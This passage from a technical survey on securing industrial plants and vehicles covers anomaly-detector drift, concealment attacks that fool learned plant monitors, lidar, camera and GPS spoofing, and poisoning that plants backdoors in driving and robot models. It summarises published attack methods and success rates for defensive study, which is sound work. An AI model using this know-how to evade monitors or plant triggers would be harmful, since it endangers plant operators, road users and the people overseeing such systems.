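This is half the chi-squared statistic from the previous section, computed after subtracting the average normal residual μ from each residual. Together, μ and the covariance matrix Σ form the reference, the record of normal behaviour with which the detector compares new data.

A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores should flag about 1% of normal readings. On SWaT, it flagged between 78% and 80% of them for four of the five detectors and 1.3% for the fifth, GeCo. The residuals had changed between the training and test recordings, though the study doesn't identify the physical cause.

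Shi and colleagues tried two remedies. One keeps the reference fixed but continually resets the threshold using scores from an earlier 12-hour window. The other also recalculates the reference every hour from an earlier 12-hour window, but pauses if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings triggered alarms. The table shows the SWaT results, with recall first and then the share of normal readings flagged.

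| Detector | AUC, original reference | Original threshold | Moving threshold | Updated reference and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 0.428 | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 0.836 | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 0.887 | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

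NSIBF improved mainly with a new threshold, while FuSAGNet also benefited from a new reference. GeCo already worked fairly well, and either change made it miss most of the attack readings. Even the lower false alarm rates would burden operators. At one reading a second, a 1.3% rate means more than 1,100 falsely flagged readings a day, although many might belong to the same episode.

Updating a detector's reference for normal behavior is risky because the recent data may contain an attack. During SWaT's ten-hour attack, updates can gradually make the attack part of that reference. Pausing updates when alarms are frequent helped some detectors, but not all. Retraining a detector on contaminated data carries the same risk.

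Shi and colleagues therefore looked for a way to decide when to update the reference. They calculated the typical score in each hour, then divided the median of these hourly scores by the value expected for normal data. They kept the original reference if the ratio was below 3 and recommended an update if it was above 10. No combination fell in between. The calculation needs no attack labels, and it led to recommended updates for seven of the fifteen combinations.

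Four of those seven improved, including all three on WADI, where GDN's AUC rose from 0.450 to 0.785. The other three became slightly worse. Updating reduced the AUC in all eight cases that did not meet the rule for updating. The mean AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates in every case, and 0.809 with updates only in the cases that met the rule.

This gain would be harder to achieve in operation, because the rule used the whole test recording to decide whether to update, and a plant would have to decide without the later readings. Shi and colleagues also chose the limits of 3 and 10 using GDN's results, although the improvement remained when they left GDN out (0.805, compared with 0.759 without updates).

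The rule worked poorly on a batch distillation plant, where the recordings are short and contain process faults instead of attacks. It recommended an update for 17 recordings, and results improved on five, got worse on eight and changed little on four.

On HAI, the training reference remained suitable and all five detectors had AUCs between 0.838 and 0.907. GDN's AUC was about 0.89 overall but ranged from 0.25 to over 0.99 across the 50 attack intervals. A threshold intended to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.2%.

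A more accurate model of normal operation didn't always detect attacks better. Shi and colleagues added a small trained component to GDN that cut its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27%. Average precision rose from 0.573 to 0.593 when they kept the original model's reference, but fell to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference for the new model. Engineers who improve a detector's predictions therefore need to retest its alarms.

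### Comparing scores without point adjustment

Other recent results look better but often come from easier tests. Bommireddy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT without point adjustment. Their detector, PhaseNet++, converts each window of readings into frequencies and checks whether related sensors keep their usual timing. They chose the threshold without using the attacks, setting it at the 99th percentile of scores on separate normal data.

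However, Bommireddy and colleagues took the normal windows in their test from the same normal recording that supplied the training data. Their detector therefore did not have to recognise normal operation during the later attack period, a task at which four of the five detectors failed in the study by Shi and colleagues. Bommireddy and colleagues also scored whole windows instead of single readings, and acknowledge that their result is not directly comparable with earlier ones.

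Even scores for the same method vary widely. PCA's F1 on SWaT is 0.35 in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, 0.65 in the study by Kreso and colleagues, and 0.833 in a comparison by Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*. The result with the lowest F1 has an AUC of 0.92, so PCA ranked the readings well, and the threshold probably explains much of the low score. Some studies choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data, which plant operators can't do because they don't know in advance which readings will be attacks.

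Complicated models often have little advantage over simple ones when the same study compares them. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2024) found that PCA and other simple methods matched or beat complex deep learning models on SWaT and WADI. In the comparison by Uray and colleagues, measuring how far all the readings were from their averages gave an F1 of 0.782, close to the 0.787 of a small transformer. It therefore makes sense for a plant to try PCA before a larger model.

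All these scores come from test facilities, where normal behaviour probably changes less than in a plant with seasonal demand, repairs and replacement equipment. Engineers could count false alarms in a working plant by running a detector alongside the existing controls for several months without letting it act.

### Do foundation models remove the need for training?

A time-series foundation model learns from a large and varied collection of recordings and can then forecast data from a system that was not in its training data. If this worked for anomaly detection, a plant could avoid training its own model.

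Uray and colleagues tested TimesFM, a foundation model from Google, without further training. They gave it 100 past readings from each SWaT sensor, asked it to forecast the next 32, and used the forecast error as the anomaly score. The F1 score was close to zero. The error rose sharply when an attack began and when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once the 100 past readings all came from the attack, the model forecast the attack as accurately as normal operation.

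The Kalman filter in the previous section has a milder form of this weakness, because its corrections gradually hide a constant sensor error. PCA did better on SWaT because it compares every reading with a fixed record of the training period, so an attack stays far from that record however long it lasts.

Uray and colleagues then trained a standard outlier detector on TimesFM's internal representations of normal readings instead of using its forecasts. This raised the F1 to 0.480, still well below PCA's 0.833.

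This was one model on one data set, so it doesn't rule out the approach. ChronosAD, a detector built on a different foundation model, is reported to perform well across many benchmarks. Uray and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the model, the data or the outlier detector. They suggest TimesFM may be better suited to detecting the moment when behaviour changes. An alarm at that moment could still be useful, but operators would have to respond before the signal disappeared.

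### One large model or many small ones?

Normal behaviour also depends on what the plant is doing. A tank level that rises by 1 mm a second is normal when the inlet is open but suspicious when it is closed. Engineers can train one model for all situations or a separate model for each.

Spotorno and colleagues argue for separate models in safety-critical systems, if a manageable number can cover the expected operating conditions. Engineers would test each model over a stated range of conditions, and the model would not change after approval. A supervising program would select or blend the models, and report when none fitted the current readings.

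Retraining one large model for a new situation changes weights that it also uses in old ones, so earlier safety test results may no longer apply. In experiments, training time-series foundation models on one data set after another substantially reduced their accuracy on the earlier ones. If engineers use separate models instead, they can add one for a new pump without retraining the others, but they still have to retest the program that chooses between them.

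Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to plant data in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*. Their detector groups recordings by valve and pump positions, and learns a normal range for each group from features such as the average level and its trend. If it can't match the current situation to a known group, it marks the case as ambiguous. A language model then explains the result to operators and helps judge ambiguous cases.

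Engineers have good reasons to prefer a single model in some plants. A single model needs no program to choose between models, and such a program can make mistakes, especially when operating conditions change. Small models may also share sensors and computers, so one fault can affect them all. If conditions vary continuously, engineers may need very many small models, and a cautious supervising program may reject so many situations that the plant rarely runs normally.

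Spotorno and colleagues accept that a large model may be better where conditions are stable and engineers control its updates tightly. Adapting the model during operation suits gradual change and saves storage, but after each update engineers must establish which earlier tests still apply. Another option is to pair a fixed large model with a simpler, well-verified fallback controller that takes over when the main controller can no longer be trusted.

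No direct test has settled the choice yet. Spotorno and colleagues present a design that, they say, still has to outperform these alternatives. The SWaT results show a danger of continual adaptation, since both TimesFM and the updated references could treat a long attack as normal. But when the plant itself changes, a fixed model flags normal operation as anomalous, as the 80% false alarm rates show. Stated limits of validity would be useful for either kind of model, because operators would know when to stop relying on it.

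### Attacks that hide from learned detectors

The attacks in these data sets are fixed recordings, so they can't adapt to a detector. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who adapt by altering sensor readings to hide an attack already disrupting the process.

Replaying old readings caused more alarms unless these attackers controlled at least 95% of the plant's signals, because the old readings no longer agreed with the live ones. The detector on the four-tank rig described earlier did worse against replay, missing an attack that replayed just one sensor.

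Attackers who kept their false readings consistent with the other sensors did much better. On WADI, they reduced the share of attack readings that the detector caught by more than four fifths while altering only a handful of sensors. As with the vehicle attack in the previous section, they could learn the method from recordings of normal operation, without details of the detector. It worked against several types of neural network, and Erba and colleagues also demonstrated it in real time on a physical testbed.

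*Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2022) later found the same problem in a wider range of detectors. It concluded that the detectors tested, which learn from data instead of using a physical model, were generally vulnerable to concealment attacks. Attacks designed for neural networks also worked surprisingly well against other designs, so adding a second learned detector may provide less protection than it seems to. The tests also show which relationships each detector checks, which can help engineers choose detectors that cover different ones.

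The attacks become less effective as the attacker controls fewer signals, so authenticating even some of the sensor messages helps. Erba and colleagues point out that the computer running the detector also needs protection, because an attacker who takes it over could alter the data there instead.

A plant can also keep running a physics-based test such as CUSUM on its most dangerous quantities, because a learned detector's recall and F1 do not bound how far an attacker can move those quantities undetected.

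## How are the cameras, lidar and radar of a vehicle checked?

A camera returns a million or more pixels, and unlike the single number from a tank gauge, their next values can't be predicted with an equation when the car turns a corner. A vehicle therefore uses a learned model to turn each image, or each point cloud of lidar distances, into a short list of objects with positions and speeds.

Residual tests still work on the model's list of detected objects. If a car was 40 m ahead a tenth of a second ago and the gap is closing at 10 m a second, it should now be 39 m ahead. But the test only covers objects the model has already found. If the model misses a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road, there is no predicted position for that person and so no residual.

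*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the difficulty of monitoring perception models to the lack of a specification. A factory robot with a laser scanner can follow an exact rule, such as keeping every obstacle farther away than its braking distance. A car that stopped for everything its laser hit would hardly move, so it has to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles, and nobody can write an exact rule for recognizing a pedestrian from pixels. A neural network's confidence is an unreliable check because it can be high even when the network is wrong.

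### False signals, altered scenes and shifted optics

A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

When a lidar sends out a laser pulse, the echo from an object 40 m away arrives about 267 billionths of a second later. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a lidar accepts a pulse from someone else's laser because it arrives through the same physical channel as the echo. A false pulse that arrives 100 billionths of a second before the real echo makes the object appear 15 m too close. Stronger false pulses can also overwrite the real echoes and remove an object from the point cloud.

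In other attacks the signal is genuine but somebody has changed the scene. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many examples. A printed patch on a car's bonnet hid the car from an object detector, and electronic displays showed cameras pedestrians who weren't there. Researchers also used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors against lidar in *Seeing is Deceiving*. The attacker emits nothing, but the mirror deflects the laser beam, so the echo can return late or not at all.

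Mud can also block part of a sensor's view, and a knock can turn a camera slightly on its mount. A one-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 50 m away by 0.87 m to the side, which may be enough to place it in the wrong lane. Attackers might cause such errors too. According to Marco Calipari's staff page at the Technical University of Munich, a paper he wrote with Kühr and colleagues on "perspective-shift attacks" against lidar and cameras won a best paper award at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026.

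### Tests on the signal

Signal-level tests check for a property of the genuine signal that an attacker can't easily reproduce. Many recent lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker doesn't know where the laser will point next and can't place false points precisely. Some also use pulse fingerprinting. Two models that researchers measured send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, which lets them reject echoes with the wrong gap.

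Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, note that manufacturers added both features to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, not for security. A more elaborate code would either need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, or shorten the lidar's range. The researchers found a way past the fingerprinting, but it required better equipment and knowledge of the lidar's scan timing.

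Each pixel on a camera's image chip responds to light slightly differently, which gives the camera a natural fingerprint. The Munich page also lists a 2026 paper on using this pattern to detect tampered images in cars while they drive. An image that an attacker substitutes on the vehicle's network should lack the pattern. A photo of a doctored road sign would pass, because the vehicle's own camera took it. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate real-time defence against laser light aimed at the lens.

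### Agreement between sensors

A camera is good at recognising objects and measuring their direction. Lidar measures shape and distance, while radar measures distance and closing speed and works better in fog. Sensor fusion combines their data, and comparing the measurements can reveal an error in one sensor.

How much fusion helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose each sensor misses a real obstacle 5% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the combined result is wrong without an attack and when an attacker fully controls one sensor.

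| The vehicle accepts an obstacle if | Misses a real one | Misses it when one sensor is blinded | Reports a false one | Reports it when one sensor is spoofed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports it | 5% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Either of two sensors reports it | 0.25% | 5% | 2% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors report it | 9.75% | 100% | 0.01% | 1% |
| At least two of three report it | 0.7% | 9.75% | 0.03% | 2% |

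With two sensors, a designer can limit the effect of either hidden obstacles or false ones, but a third sensor makes it possible to limit both by majority vote. In The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, the driver-assistance company Mobileye describes such a vote, in which the car follows the lidar if the camera and radar disagree. Voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lane is clear, but there may be no majority on a distance, because three sensors can report three different values. Mobileye also uses data from other cars, and gives less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored.

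The percentages assume independent errors, and an attacker can try to make the errors coincide. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that ordinary lidar spoofing did not disrupt camera-lidar fusion. They then placed the false points in the cone of space where the camera had already detected an object. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so the false points matched the camera's detection even though they gave the wrong distance. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that this attack compromised three kinds of camera-lidar fusion and that three defences designed for lidar spoofing did not detect it. An independent radar measurement of distance could expose the error if the fusion software gives it enough weight.

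A single object can also deceive two sensors at once. Gupta and Passerone cite researchers who 3D-printed objects to attack camera and lidar together.

Fusion therefore makes attacks harder but does not prevent them all. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly concludes that fusion helps against attacks on one sensor, but that adaptive attackers can still bias the result. For example, hiding an object from the lidar leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates the fusion and the attack continues long enough at close range. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) reviewed 48 studies and found limited real-world testing and no defences that account for consistency between sensors.

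A car can also check its lidar scan against those of its neighbours, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. The method assumes that an attacker can usually spoof only one vehicle at a time. It needs neighbours that can see the same place, and a reason to trust the data they send.

### Consistency over time and with physics

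Real objects obey physical rules that a crudely faked object may break. They don't jump between scans, and a solid object blocks the laser, so the lidar should receive no echoes from the space behind it. Radar measures closing speed from the change in the wave's frequency, and this speed should match the change in measured distance. If the distance shrinks by 1 m every tenth of a second, the measured speed should be 10 m a second.

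A vehicle can also ignore objects until they have appeared in several scans, which filters out brief false detections but delays its response to real objects. At ten scans a second, waiting for three scans takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 5 m.

These checks assume that false objects behave inconsistently, which is not always true. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a vehicle with a fixed pattern that looks different from each angle. As this vehicle and the one observing it move, the detector's error changes smoothly, so the patterned vehicle can appear to drift out of its lane while staying in it. The false path has no jumps for a tracking filter to reject, like the slow ramp on the tank gauge. The tests used recorded driving scenes with the pattern rendered in, chosen so that the viewing angle changed enough for the illusion to work.

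### Does the input resemble the training data?

Another kind of monitor scores how unfamiliar each input is. It may examine the image, the numbers inside the neural network or the network's output. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several reasons an input may be unfamiliar. A dog on the road is a novelty if the model has no category for dogs. Fog and sensor noise degrade a familiar scene, while an overturned truck is a known object in an unusual position.

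These cases need different responses. A backup sensor or noise filter may help in fog, but neither gives the model a category for dogs.

Ferreira and colleagues challenge the assumption behind the monitor, that unfamiliar inputs are the dangerous ones. A model may work well in unfamiliar conditions such as light snow, yet fail on a clear day. If it is wrong on 20 of 100 unfamiliar images and 18 of 900 familiar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise 80 alarms about images the model handled correctly and miss 18 of the 38 errors. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. They also expect deliberate attacks to fool general-purpose monitors, so designers have to test against such attacks separately.

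### Turning a score into a calibrated alarm

An unfamiliarity score has no natural unit, so engineers have to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets this limit from data, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Engineers run the monitor on n ordinary inputs that they kept out of training, and store the scores. For each new input, they calculate

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

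The monitor raises an alarm if p is no greater than the chosen false alarm rate. With 999 stored scores and a rate of 1%, this happens when the new score is among the ten highest of the 1,000. If the new input comes from the same conditions as the stored ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however the scores are distributed.

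That figure is an average over all the sets of inputs the engineers might have stored. With 999 scores, the false alarm rate for any one set will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. A rate of 1% is a lot for a camera, since at ten images a second it means 360 false alarms an hour. Engineers can choose a lower rate, but they then need to store more scores.

The same method can produce a set of possible answers instead of an alarm. For a blurred speed sign, the set might contain both 30 and 80. If such sets include the correct answer at least 99% of the time, the car can safely apply the lower limit in most cases.

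The guarantee requires stored and new scores to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This fails when conditions change. If engineers collect the scores in summer, the detector may raise alarms on far more than 1% of images in the first foggy week of autumn, much as most of the industrial detectors did on SWaT. Consecutive images cause a related problem because they are so similar, and at ten images a second, 999 of them cover less than two minutes of one road.

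An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between conditions. If 5% of driving takes place at night, a monitor that raises false alarms on 20% of night images and no daytime images still meets its 1% target. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately if they have enough data for each.

The calculation also doesn't limit how many errors the monitor misses. A monitor that produced random scores would have the same 1% false alarm rate but would detect almost no errors. An attacker who can find an input that deceives the model but receives an ordinary score would cause no more alarms than normal driving.

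### Checking the vehicle's position

The satellite consistency tests and authentication described earlier use only satellite signals, but cars and drones can also check their satellite position against sensors that don't depend on those signals. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation, and wheel sensors count wheel rotations. The vehicle uses these measurements to predict its position from the last known one, then compares the prediction with the satellite position.

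The prediction gets worse with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute. A 1% error in the assumed wheel size adds 10 m per kilometre. A sudden 50 m jump in the position from satellite navigation is therefore easy to detect, while a slow drift may look like ordinary sensor error.

An attacker may also make false GPS positions match the vehicle's real movement. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (Jung and Yoon, 2025) assumes an attacker who measures that movement with an additional IMU. In the paper's experiments, the attacker could inject false values undetected.

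Attackers can also target the inertial sensors. Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim, in an abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), studied two widely used drone autopilots. A false rotation reading changes the drone's flight at once, but the software that estimates its position shows no inconsistency until the slower satellite updates arrive. Their attack steered drones into a target area of 10 m radius more than 85% of the time, evaded an advanced anomaly detector and also worked on real drones.

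Matching each lidar scan against a stored map gives a position check that doesn't get worse with distance travelled. But *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused lidar positioning errors of more than 4.2 m in tests on ground vehicles, and a car is typically less than 1 m from its lane markings.

Most self-driving systems fuse these sources and, as in the least-squares test, give more weight to the more precise ones. For satellite and lidar positions with standard errors σₛ and σₗ, the satellite's weight is

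w = (1/σₛ²) ÷ (1/σₛ² + 1/σₗ²)

If the standard error is 1 m for the satellite position and 0.1 m for the lidar position, the satellite's weight is about 1%, and a false satellite offset of 3 m moves the fused position by 3 cm. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, the lidar's standard error might rise to 1 m. The satellite's weight is then 50%, and the same offset moves the fused position by 1.5 m. After that shift, a filter that discards outliers may reject the lidar's correct position.

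In 2020, Junjie Shen and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit such moments. In their attack, FusionRipper, a spoofer follows the car, waits for the fusion to become vulnerable, then shifts the estimated position sideways until the car leaves the road or enters the wrong lane. They tested it on recorded drives and in simulation. At the time, researchers generally believed fusion could defend against satellite spoofing.

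In the follow-up paper *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues used the car's cameras to detect lane markings and compared the car's position in the lane with the fused position. This can reveal a sideways deviation and help correct it. The check needs visible markings and can't detect a forward or backward shift in the fused position along a straight lane.

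### What physical tests have shown

Sato and colleagues ran the most demanding lidar tests described here, on a closed road. They used a roadside device to track a lidar on the roof of an approaching car from about 110 m away and try to hide a pedestrian from it. At 60 km/h, the attack on a Livox Horizon lidar succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. But automated driving software was not controlling the car, and the pedestrian stood 2 m outside its lane.

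Against a Hesai AT128 lidar with pulse fingerprinting, the attack at 60 km/h succeeded 100% of the time at 40 to 50 m, 87% at 30 to 40 m and 50% at 20 to 30 m. The 50% rate is weak evidence of the attack's effect, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack.

In separate tests, the open-source driving system Autoware.ai controlled a vehicle. At up to 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden, but without the attack it had stopped 7 m short. At up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Autoware.ai found obstacles by grouping lidar points that were close together, so these tests do not show whether camera-lidar fusion would have prevented the crash. Robotaxi companies may also have unpublished defences.

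Production cars did better in tests of altered road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide signs from a camera. They drove four recent car models from popular brands past stop signs and 25 mph signs, starting about 50 m away.

| Test | What was tested | Speed | Result |
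|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hidden from lidar | Commercial lidar and detection software, not driving the car | 60 km/h | At least 96% success beyond 20 m |
| Mock car hidden from lidar | Research vehicle under Autoware.ai's control | Up to 5 km/h | Collision |
| False wall shown to lidar | Research vehicle under Autoware.ai's control | Up to 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped |
| Road signs hidden from camera | Four cars on sale | 5 mph (8 km/h) | 2 of 30 combinations succeeded |

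Each of the 30 combinations consisted of an attack, the research model used to design it, a car and a type of sign. The two successful combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies transferred the attacks between research models. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

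Sign memory is a likely reason for the difference. In three of the four cars, the display still showed a sign at the right place after the researchers had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the camera could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. Memory also makes false signs more dangerous, because one mistaken detection is enough. If each of the ten moments has an independent 10% chance of a mistaken detection, the car registers the false sign 65% of the time.

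Confirmed attacks on cars outside the laboratory are still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning, according to the abstract of a VehicleSec keynote by André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity.

### From a misperception to a manoeuvre

Deceiving a perception model doesn't determine what the vehicle does next. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) describes this with a state machine, which lists driving modes and the permitted changes between them. The example car can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking.

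An attacker might try to stop a car by showing it a false obstacle. A cautiously programmed car slows down, which brings it closer to stopping. A car programmed to keep traffic moving may drive around the obstacle, so the attacker would have to make several lanes look blocked.

If the attacker controls the car's next action with probability α, and the car would have taken that action anyway with probability p, then

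chance of the intended action = α + (1 − α)p

If an attack makes a car slow down 60% of the time, and the car still slows down 5% of the time when the attack fails, the total chance of slowing down is 62%. If the next step, from slowing to stopping, has a 55% chance, the car completes both steps 34% of the time. The attacker's best choice at the first step also depends on how vulnerable the later steps are, even if those steps use different sensors.

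Choi and colleagues illustrate their framework with examples but report no road tests. They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine and that a failed attack leaves the car behaving normally. They acknowledge that a failed attack might instead cause an action that neither the attacker nor the defender intended. A defender therefore can't assume that every failed attack is harmless, since a car that swerves around a false obstacle may hit a real one.

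## How can training data or a malicious update corrupt a model?

The attacks in the previous section cause properly trained perception models to produce wrong outputs. An attacker can also corrupt a model before it reaches the vehicle or plant, so that it produces wrong outputs even when every sensor reading is correct.

### From data collection to packaging

Developers usually collect data, label it, train a model, compress it to fit a small computer, and package it for delivery. The table shows what an attacker could change at each stage.

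| Stage | What an attacker could change | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Add or alter recordings | Recordings that disagree with other logs |
| Labelling | Give chosen examples a wrong label | Labels that a second person would not choose |
| Training | Alter the training program, its random numbers or the finished weights | A different model when someone repeats the training |
| Compression | Prepare a model that misbehaves only after compression rounds its weights | Different answers before and after compression |
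| Packaging | Replace the model file or its settings | A file that doesn't match the approved copy |

Some of these traces are hard to use. Repeating the training is expensive and often gives slightly different weights even without an attack, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. A signature on the finished package protects only the last stage, since it remains valid even if the model was corrupt when the developer signed it.

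Bad data can also get in by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes how missing labels or misaligned time windows can leave recordings of an attack in a plant's normal data, which can weaken an anomaly detector.

### Poisoning that lowers accuracy and poisoning that plants a backdoor

Poisoning means corrupting training data or training contributions so that the model misbehaves. The simplest kind makes the model worse at its ordinary task. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) cite an attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They expect developers to notice such an attack because the model would do badly on ordinary test data.

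A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. The attacker wants training to minimise

error on ordinary examples + λ × error on triggered examples

where the triggered examples have the attacker's chosen answer and λ sets how much they count. An attacker who can only add data influences this balance through the number of poisoned examples. A large neural network usually has enough capacity to learn both tasks.

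Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because their images don't contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sticker that appears by chance on one road sign in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 signs has about a 90% chance of not containing the sticker. If it does contain one, the error lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration. They trained a detector on images of American traffic signs and added copies of some images with a picture about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

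The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with a yellow square trigger as speed limits, and slightly more of those marked with a picture of a bomb or a flower. The detector trained with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy on unmarked signs, compared with 90.0% for a clean model. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

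In the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on unmarked speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The averages don't show this drop, but testing each class separately might have raised suspicion.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the yellow-square model on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on unmarked signs and 61.6% on marked ones, a drop of 13.3 points. A clean model retrained the same way dropped only 2.5 points on marked signs.

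### Recent attacks on driving, robot and power-grid models

Recent attacks use natural-looking triggers and affect a machine's actions as well as its image labels. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a driving system in which one model predicts the next few video frames and a second plans the car's path from that prediction.

Edited training clips showed an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet in the first four frames but not in the next four. A model trained on these clips learned to predict that such riders disappear. The planning model was trained only on clean data, but it relied on the false prediction and continued towards the rider.

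The table compares this result with others. The success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's intended outcome occurred.

| Model | Trigger | Share of training data poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model (Shuai and colleagues) | Rider with a yellow helmet | 2.5% | 70.0% |
| The same driving model | The same rider | 5% | 86.2% |
| Robot models in simulation (Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*) | Extra object on the table | 1% | 78.2% on average |
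| Real robot arm (the same study) | Blue cup | About 1% | 57.5% (46 of 80 trials) |

A clean version of the driving model failed in the same way in 12.5% of the tests with the rider, so the backdoor did not cause every failure. Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths without letting the system drive, so they did not measure collisions. The poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on ordinary scenes, so a developer who compared only those scores would have preferred it.

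Inputs other than the trigger also caused the dangerous behaviour. A rider in blue clothes did so in 24.6% of tests, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Developers who test many kinds of rider might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger.

The robot models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction and put a trigger object on a plate whenever that object was present. On the real arm, two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each task were enough to cause this in more than half the trials. Without the trigger, the poisoned model completed its proper task 60% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a clean model.

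Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who also controls the fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. Two earlier attacks, which used fixed triggers and ordinary mixed training, averaged at most 15.5% in simulation with the same 1% of poisoned data. A supplier who trains the model is therefore more dangerous than someone who can only insert a few recordings.

An attacker who can alter only the training data can still plant a backdoor. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slightly unusual starting position of a robot's joints as the trigger, and the robot failed its task more than 90% of the time when it started in that position. They imagine a maintenance technician setting the position during calibration. The camera images look normal, so checking them would not reveal the trigger.

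Weather, lighting and size affect how well visible triggers work. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), mud marks deceived four lane detectors between 68% and 77% of the time in normal conditions and between 62% and 72% at night. Shrinking the mark from 40 to 10 pixels across reduced the attack's success rate against one detector from 74% to 32%.

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs also varies. *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for an object detector, and found that attack success levelled off once poisoned examples exceeded 0.9% of the training data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger and poisoned between 10% and 40% of the data. Patterns involving more vehicles needed more poisoned examples.

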